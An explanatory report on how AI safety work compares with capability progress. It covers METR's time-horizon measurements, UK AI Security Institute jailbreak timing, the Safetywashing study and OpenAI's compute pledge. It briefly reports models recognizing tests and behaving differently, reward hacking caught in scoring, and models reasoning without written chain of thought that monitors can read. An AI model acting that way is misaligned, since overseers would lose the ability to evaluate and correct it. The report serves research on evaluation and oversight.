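# How AI developers and regulators try to keep safety work in step with capability progress

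## What it means for safety work to keep up

Safety work on AI models includes research on how to make them behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, protections against misuse, and laws. It keeps up with capability work when the tests, protections and rules in force suit the models that exist at the time. This is hard because AI companies release new models every few months, each usually more capable than the last, while a new safety method may take a year to develop and a law several years to pass. A protection that would have been adequate when its designers began work may be inadequate when they finish.

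A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers examine these models with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially what it could do that is dangerous. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff connect the model to software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks and fix any failures caused by the setup before running the real test. Without this step, a low score might reflect a bad setup rather than the model's ability.

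A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on misuse, monitoring, or protection against theft. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set out their tests, thresholds and responses in a written policy called a frontier safety framework. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests find that a model can give novices real help in making biological weapons, then the developer adds tighter security, limits on use and live monitoring.

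An if-then commitment relies on the unstated assumption that the test in the "if" half will detect when a model reaches the threshold, and that the safeguard in the "then" half will be ready at that point.

### What can fall behind

Safety research may lag because its success is hard to recognize. If a model hides its misbehavior, researchers cannot easily tell whether it has become safer, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may make safety harder to speed up than capabilities. Some evidence from capability work fits the argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that work without such checks may not have sped up as much. In November 2026 METR asked models to do a piece of safety work, designing new AI evaluations.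 METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. One such exercise can't settle how much AI will help safety research, but it suggests that the help will arrive unevenly.

Safety work can make progress and still fall behind capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), argues that more capable models have so far also been better aligned on several measures. But according to the essay, the improvement is too small given the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

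Testing of particular models can lag even when research goes well. One of METR's evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable release. Its results page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published measurement. Tests also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them or rule out a danger. In May 2026 METR marked its measurements as unreliable for any model able to handle software tasks that take a human more than about 16 hours. An update with much longer tasks followed in November.

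Replacing a saturated test gets more expensive as models improve, because people have to attempt the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a test with 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two human attempts per task would take 3,200 hours of specialist labor and likely cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. Money won't fix every weakness, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. FAR.AI (2026), in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, adds that some evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power that models use in deployment, which could make the models look weaker than they are.

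The company managers, regulators and legislatures that act on the results work at their own pace. Bengio and colleagues contrast models that improve significantly from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A rule can go out of date in the meantime. Some rules single out powerful models by the computing power used to train them, but developers have since learned to raise performance by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the rule's threshold. Chan and colleagues expect that faster AI progress could leave institutions less prepared than they are now, but allow that it could also push governments into reforms they would otherwise postpone.

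### Ways to close the gap

Developers and governments can do safety work faster, require safety conditions to be met before capabilities advance, or slow capability work down.

Speeding up safety work is the easiest option for a company to accept because it leaves the capability schedule unchanged. OpenAI tried this in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment. Developers have since begun to use AI models for parts of safety research, hoping that the same tools will speed up both safety and capability work. How well this works depends on whether AI can help with research whose results are hard to check. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* expresses doubt that current models could take over the research, arguing that alignment needs many rounds of experiment, which AI can assist but not replace, and that companies will meanwhile keep deploying models in settings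 where mistakes do more harm.

Frontier safety frameworks tie capability steps to safety conditions. The AI company Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and for two years the policy relied on testing at set intervals. Its 2026 successor puts more weight on published safety goals and periodic Risk Reports, so it combines safety conditions with an attempt to speed up safety work. Laws can set deadlines for testing, reporting and review that a company cannot revise by itself. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, can check whether the developer has met its conditions.

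It matters a lot who makes that judgment. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's own decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. They also note that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

Pacing, or deliberately slowing capability work, gives research, testing and institutions more time all at once. It also requires developers to give up the most. The "four fake graphs" essay describes society's lack of preparation as perhaps the best argument for a pause, but calls a pause impractical and expresses doubt that governments would use the time well. In practice, pacing overlaps with the use of conditions, because an unmet condition can delay development. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to halt further development at a "Critical" level of capability until its safeguards meet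 a set standard.

All three options require some idea of how large the gap is and whether it is growing or shrinking, so METR and others try to measure capability and safety side by side. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. They want to know about differential progress (how fast safety progresses compared with capability) and the oversight gap (the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets).

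### How far capability moves during a safety project

Simple arithmetic shows what a difference in schedules can do. If a quantity doubles every $D$ months, then over $t$ months it grows by the factor

$$2^{t/D}$$

because $t/D$ is the number of doublings that fit into the period. A common yardstick for capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put its doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks drawn largely from software work.

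At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold. A team might spend that year building a monitoring system for a model with a time horizon of eight hours, or one working day. If the trend holds, the best models will have a time horizon of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, by the time the team is done.

The next table compares that pace with a doubling time of seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave a long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

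| Length of the safety project | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | 100 times | 11 times |

The faster pace of capability progress hardly matters for a two-week evaluation, but it matters a great deal for anything that takes as long as passing a law. This is a reason to write rules that can be updated without restarting the whole process.

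The doubling time behind the factor of ten looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month figure would put one-year growth between 8 and 13 times. Measurements of single models are much less certain, and the pace may change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, applied the older trend to the best model at the time, which had a time horizon of about five hours, and got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra raised the guess to 24 hours to allow for a faster trend. By early March a newer model was already estimated at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated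 AI capabilities (again)*.

The larger limit is that a time horizon ten times longer does not make a model ten times as dangerous. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not even double the share of work that AI can automate, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways when it does fail. Time horizons also differ between fields, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

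Danger depends on which skills a model has, who can use it and what safeguards surround it. It could rise more slowly than the time horizon, or jump when a modest gain lets a model finish an attack it previously could not. Some safeguards also lose effectiveness faster than others. A check on customers' identities should work about as well whether a model's time horizon is long or short, but a monitor that looks for sabotage in a model's work has to read more work, and more complicated work, as the horizon grows. The factor of ten is best used for planning, as a rough indication of how different the models will be when a project ends.

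### Effort and results

Claims that safety work is keeping up often rest on different kinds of evidence. Input measures count resources such as money, staff and computing power. Activity measures count what people do with those resources, such as running tests and publishing reports. Outcome measures are meant to show whether risk went down.

OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety was about an input. The twelve safety frameworks of 2025 are a form of activity. Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have little public information and no standard audits for checking whether companies follow them.

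Good outcome measures are rare. One of the closest comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that measures how long its testers need to find "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is real progress, but the testers could still get past the protections of every system they tried, and several hours of skilled work will not deter a determined attacker.

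Counts of harm are also hard to interpret. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This increase can't show whether a given use of AI became riskier, because the total also depends on how many people use AI and how diligently others record its failures.

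The measures that are most informative about risk also tend to take the most work. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for companies that automate their own AI research. Their list includes inputs, activities and outcomes, though they do not sort the metrics that way. They rate two inputs, the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, as relatively straightforward to track. Tracking an activity, such as how researchers divide their time, takes somewhat more effort. The most demanding of their oversight metrics is a retrospective check of whether the oversight worked.

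## Measuring capability and safety side by side

Checking whether safety work is keeping up requires measuring both capability and safety and finding a fair way to compare them. Capability measurement is much further along. METR's time horizon gives one number per model for models going back to 2019, while the UK AI Security Institute's first public record of how well safeguards hold covers about two years. Researchers documented in 2024 that many other safety scores tend to rise whenever models become more capable, so a better score may not reflect any safety work.

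### How METR finds a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience, to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. About four people attempt a typical task, according to Fithian. METR defines the task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.

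The models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. Staff look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the job, and correct those scores. METR now has a success rate for each model on each task, next to the time the task takes a person, and fits a curve to those results for each model:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is human time, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task of that length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers chosen to match the data. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of task length lowers it by $\beta$. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

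$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha = 4.2$, $\beta = 0.6$ and time is in minutes. The time horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The model would succeed on about 24% of eight-hour tasks, and its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less. The short end of this curve is relevant to someone who needs reliable work from a model, and the long end to someone who worries that it might succeed once at something dangerous.

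The 50% figure is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR at one point put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found something similar across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. So a model with a two-hour time horizon could still reliably do a particular five-hour task, and for a dangerous ability that one task may be what matters.

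METR warns against reading the time horizon as how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also those of someone new to the work, such as a freelancer, because the tasks come with little background. An employee who knows the code would often finish sooner.

### The trend from March 2025 to January 2026

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster toward the end of that period. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour.

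METR's next big revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. The overall doubling time stayed at seven months, but the estimates for recent years got shorter.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
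| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original results for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the change within a row comes from the choice of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, even though the models had not changed. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones makes the trend steeper, and METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for deciding which tasks to add. The differences between rows are even larger. Starting the trend in 2024 gives a doubling time less than half as long as starting it in 2019, though it is based on fewer models.

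All of this concerns software and closely related work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found no sign of the recent acceleration on at least one benchmark, WeirdML V2. Models work on it without external tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

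### Saturation

The January task set was adequate for a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed how long humans would take on many of them.

The interval gets this wide when a model passes nearly every task. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the model fails. With only a handful of failures, a steep curve that crosses 50% early and a shallow one that crosses it much later can fit the results about equally well. The test still gives a fairly good idea of the least the model can do, but it no longer gives a useful upper limit.

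That is a serious problem for a frontier safety framework, which relies on tests to show that a model has not reached a threshold. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a time horizon of 24 hours, the measurement of Opus 4.6 could not have shown whether the promise applied. The developer would have had to rely on expert judgment or treat the model as if it had reached the threshold.

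METR anticipated the problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributed the problem to the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, and concluded that METR had to build longer ones.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published results on the new tasks in November. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. The doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days), longer than the 89 days in the table above, but the tasks and models both differ, so the comparison doesn't show a slowdown.

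*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This is consistent with a 27-hour time horizon. On a curve as steep as the invented one above, a model with that horizon would complete 40-hour tasks about 42% of the time.

The 27-hour figure has a weaker basis than the one-hour figure from March 2025, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Most of the times for long tasks were already estimates in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler calculated how errors in the human times could affect the older results. If the times were all too high or too low by about as much as one skilled person differs from another, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A shift of up to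 that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors that affect all tasks equally barely change the doubling time, which is why it held up so well in that analysis. An error that grows with task length would change it more. For instance, if METR had tended to give its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

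It has also become harder to choose tasks that represent the work people care about. AI research involves picking promising questions and recognizing weak arguments, and no program can score those reliably. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. In the evaluation-design task, METR staff found none of the models' proposals useful, but according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. METR's Matt Putz described such work as "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

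Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that this gap matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam estimated that, at 80% reliability, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times higher.

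The title of Naam's essay overstates what the comparison shows. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from another capability index, so they aren't METR's own measurements, and METR never presented its tasks as typical office work. METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Still, anyone who uses the time horizon to predict when AI will take over research should expect their date to be too early, possibly by a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes a more direct approach by studying the company's own research records, though the company can redact that evidence.

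### What the UK AI Security Institute measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers both capability and safeguards. The institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, mainly in areas that matter for national security and public safety, such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says the results are aggregated to show broad trends. Aggregation protects sensitive details about particular models and dangers, but it keeps outsiders from checking which developer improved and by how much.

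The institute sorts cybersecurity tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Computer Weekly reported that in 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which a person would need up to ten years of experience to do. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

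The eight-month doubling time is already out of date. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for its narrow set of cyber tasks at "every few months", and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A developer that had planned its cyber safeguards around the eight-month figure would have fallen behind within half a year.

The institute measures safeguards by timing its own experts as they search for universal jailbreaks. The roughly 40-fold increase between model generations comes from these tests. Expert hours are a better measure than a count of blocked requests because they give a rough estimate of the effort an attack takes. A safeguard that takes several hours to defeat will stop curious or impatient people, and it gives a developer a chance to notice repeated attempts.

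The UK AI Security Institute found that the time needed is rising only for "certain models and categories" of misuse. According to techUK, protection varies substantially between developers and kinds of misuse.

Much of this variation probably comes from developers' choices. A company that considers biological weapons its gravest risk may build special filters and monitoring for that subject, which do little against fraud or hacking. Some harmful requests are also easier to recognize than others. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous has few innocent explanations, but attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions about computer security. A developer that blocked all of those questions would lose legitimate users, so it has reason to accept weaker protection there. Differences between companies may also reflect their money, their staff, and how they release their models.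 If people can download a model and run it themselves, filters on the company's servers don't apply.

The hours measure the effort of the first person to succeed. If that person shares the method, everyone else can skip the work until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The developer's speed in doing so matters about as much as the initial hours, but the hours don't measure it. Testers who have spent two years getting around safeguards should also be faster than when they began, so the 40-fold figure may understate how much safeguards improved. Better AI tools for attackers would have the opposite effect.

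### Capability that makes oversight harder

Safety includes detecting when a model misbehaves during its own work, as well as making sure it refuses harmful requests. To detect misbehavior, developers often have people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Progress in capability can directly undo progress in this part of safety, because a model that can work out more without writing it down leaves less reasoning to check.

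*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an idea of how fast this ability has grown. It puts the model's 50% time horizon on tasks solved without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because this set of tasks is also close to saturation. The same team's median forecast, using data up to April 2026, had been that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of the new estimate is above the forecast for 2028.

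In a May 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute examined how well today's oversight methods would work as models improve and what could weaken them.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the ordinary benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything apart from general capability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

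The researchers first needed a single capability score for each model. They collected results on twelve common benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, so that benchmarks with more varied scores would not count for more.

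Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ the most. Ren and colleagues call the list of weights $PC_1$, and the score of model $i$ is

$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks. Scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model by 2024 standards, to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen-1.5.

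The next step was to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. This statistic ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they place the models. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Take five models numbered from least to most capable. If a safety benchmark ranks them the same way except that it swaps the top two, the correlation is 0.9, and the benchmark has added very little. If their safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the correlation is only 0.3, so the benchmark is picking up something else. That something need not be safety, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a badly designed test can also have a low correlation. A negative value would mean that models do worse on safety as they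 become more capable.

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%, which was the reference point for judging what counts as high. Anything below 40% counted as low.

Two of the most popular measures of alignment correlated with general capability about as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks do. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, where AI models grade conversations. Both scores correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so a developer could have improved its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many, but not all, other safety benchmarks, and they found it hard to predict which ones would be separate from capability.

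Even when a safety measure correlates highly with capability, improvement on it can matter, because users are safer if a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But capability work would have produced that gain anyway, so it isn't evidence that safety research is speeding up relative to capability research, or that a company's safety program is working. To show that its program is working, a developer would have to show that its model does better on the measure than others of similar capability.

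One objection is that alignment and capability differ in kind. Capability is what a model can do, and alignment is whether it uses that ability to pursue the intended goal. A model could keep its skills in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal, so researchers need to study alignment even if the two usually improve together. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist in more capable models, then current alignment benchmarks are not detecting them. The objection may therefore justify alignment research, but it doesn't justify relying on those benchmarks.

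The correlation is also hard to interpret, because the companies that train the most capable models tend to have the largest safety teams. Their models could lead on both counts because the companies worked on both. A correlation across 26 models cannot separate that explanation from one in which capability raises the safety score by itself. On MT-Bench, the correlation was still 64.2% among base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into chat assistants, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. These results make the second explanation more likely for that benchmark.

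This criticism applies less to later safety measures. The expert time needed to defeat safeguards varies a lot between developers and between kinds of misuse, and general capability can hardly explain why the same model is well protected against one kind of misuse and poorly against another. Models become harder to monitor as they get better at solving problems without written reasoning, which is the opposite of the relation between capability and safety that worried Ren and colleagues. The "four fake graphs" essay argues that models have become better aligned but not by enough. Judging that requires knowing how much safety a given level of capability requires, which no correlation can show.

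### Whether one scale can hold both

METR and the UK AI Security Institute both measure in hours of skilled human work, but comparing the two trends directly could mislead. At a doubling every eight months, the length of cyber tasks that models can do grows eightfold in two years. The time needed to defeat safeguards grew about 40-fold between model generations. It would be naive to conclude from these figures that safety is ahead by a factor of five.

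The hours measure different things, however. A model can now do a ten-hour cyber task for an attacker repeatedly and at low cost, while an attacker may have to spend ten hours defeating a safeguard only once. The 40-fold increase also started from a few minutes, where almost any effort by the developer would produce a large multiple, and it describes cases where safeguards improved, not the average across all models and kinds of misuse. Comparing the two numbers would require knowing how many attackers are willing to spend those hours and how much harm each could then do.

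Even capability by itself lacks a scale with equal steps. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts it with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI has that property, so Lewis argues that claims about models improving "exponentially" depend on the measure as well as on the models. Fithian found that a tenfold increase in task length is not always an equal step in difficulty, which supports part of this argument, and much longer tasks may not get harder at a steady rate.

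More reassuringly, Fithian also found that plotting each model's estimated general ability, without converting it into human time, gave almost the same picture as METR's chart after rescaling. So the order of the models and the broad upward trend probably don't depend much on using hours as the unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, doesn't use a human unit at all, which makes it harder to interpret.

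Safety has no comparable general score, and one may not exist. Resistance to misuse, honesty and ease of monitoring are separate properties, and one can improve while another gets worse in the same model. An average would hide the weakest property, which is the one most likely to allow an attack or accident. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, which avoids the problem of units but means it can't show how much faster one property is improving than the other.

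Capability and safety can't yet be measured on one scale, but narrower comparisons are feasible. An evaluator can measure how well models perform one dangerous kind of task and how hard it is to bypass the safeguards that stop the same models from helping with it. Monitoring allows a closer comparison, because an evaluator can test a monitor on an AI agent of known ability and measure how much of the agent's misbehavior it catches. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set out a plan to find scaling laws for automated monitors, meaning rules for how their effectiveness changes. If the share of misbehavior that monitors catch fell steadily as agents improved, a developer could estimate how long it had to build better monitoring before its current system became inadequate.

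## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment

A company can protect safety research by reserving resources for it. Researchers need computing power to train models and run experiments, and the teams inside an AI company compete for the same chips. A team with a product due next month can usually make a more urgent case than a team studying a danger that may be years away. If the company has promised the safety team a fixed share, that team doesn't have to argue for computing power again every few months. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, but less than a year later it disbanded the team that was supposed to benefit most.

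### The July 2023 pledge

OpenAI called the new team Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team focused on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI believed could arrive within the decade. Alignment methods then relied on people to judge a model's behavior, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people won't be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves.

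The goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, mainly by building an AI that could do alignment research. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The pledge therefore covered only computing power that OpenAI had, or had arranged to get, by July 2023. OpenAI described the new team as its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with problems such as misuse and bias.

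People soon stopped mentioning these details. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Someone who read only that post would probably have assumed that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its computing power every year.

### What the team received

The main account of what happened next is Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which draws on conversations with about six people familiar with the team's work. They all said that the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned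 down the team's requests.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work afterward, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said that the shortage had existed from the start, which, if true, means the boardroom conflict can't be the whole explanation.

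The team did produce some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But according to one source, the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of the company's wider research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

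Most of the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from anonymous sources. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike's public statement supports the account of a shortage but gives no amounts. The team was probably short of computing power, but whether OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge depends on how one reads them.

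### Reading the pledge

A fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. If OpenAI's computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a fifth of the July 2023 stock makes up this share of the total:

$$s_t = \frac{0.2}{g^t}$$

Suppose OpenAI's total computing power triples each year while the amount reserved for alignment stays fixed. The reserved share would fall from 20% to about 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.25% after four. OpenAI could keep such a promise in full while alignment came to use only a small share of its computing power.

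The wording also doesn't specify how much the team should get each year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first with most of the total in the final year. The next table compares these readings with a fifth of the computing power the company has each year. The numbers are again invented, with 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700.

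| Reading of the pledge | Share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.19% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.63% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On these numbers, alignment would get a tenth as much computing power under the most generous reading of a fixed pledge as it would from an ongoing share of OpenAI's computing power. Under the other two readings, it would get a fortieth as much.

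The third reading is especially bad for research, because a team with almost no computing power for three years can't run the early experiments it needs to learn how to use a large amount in the fourth. But this reading is hard to rule out. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time left.

A shrinking share of computing power matters less for alignment experiments on small models, which don't need more chips when the company trains a larger model. But a team that wants to test an oversight method on the newest model needs enough chips to run and retrain that model. Each test takes more computing power as the company's models grow, so a fixed amount allows fewer and fewer tests.

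### OpenAI's response

After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked him and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". Kahn reports that they described putting more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones.

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years and that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman also described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

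OpenAI was right that it had never promised all the computing power to one team, since it had expected many teams to contribute when it announced the pledge. But in that announcement, it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of existing products as separate work. If filters for ChatGPT now count toward the 20%, OpenAI could reach the figure without any additional research on superintelligence. Altman also left the words "secured to date" out of his post, which made the pledge sound larger than it was.

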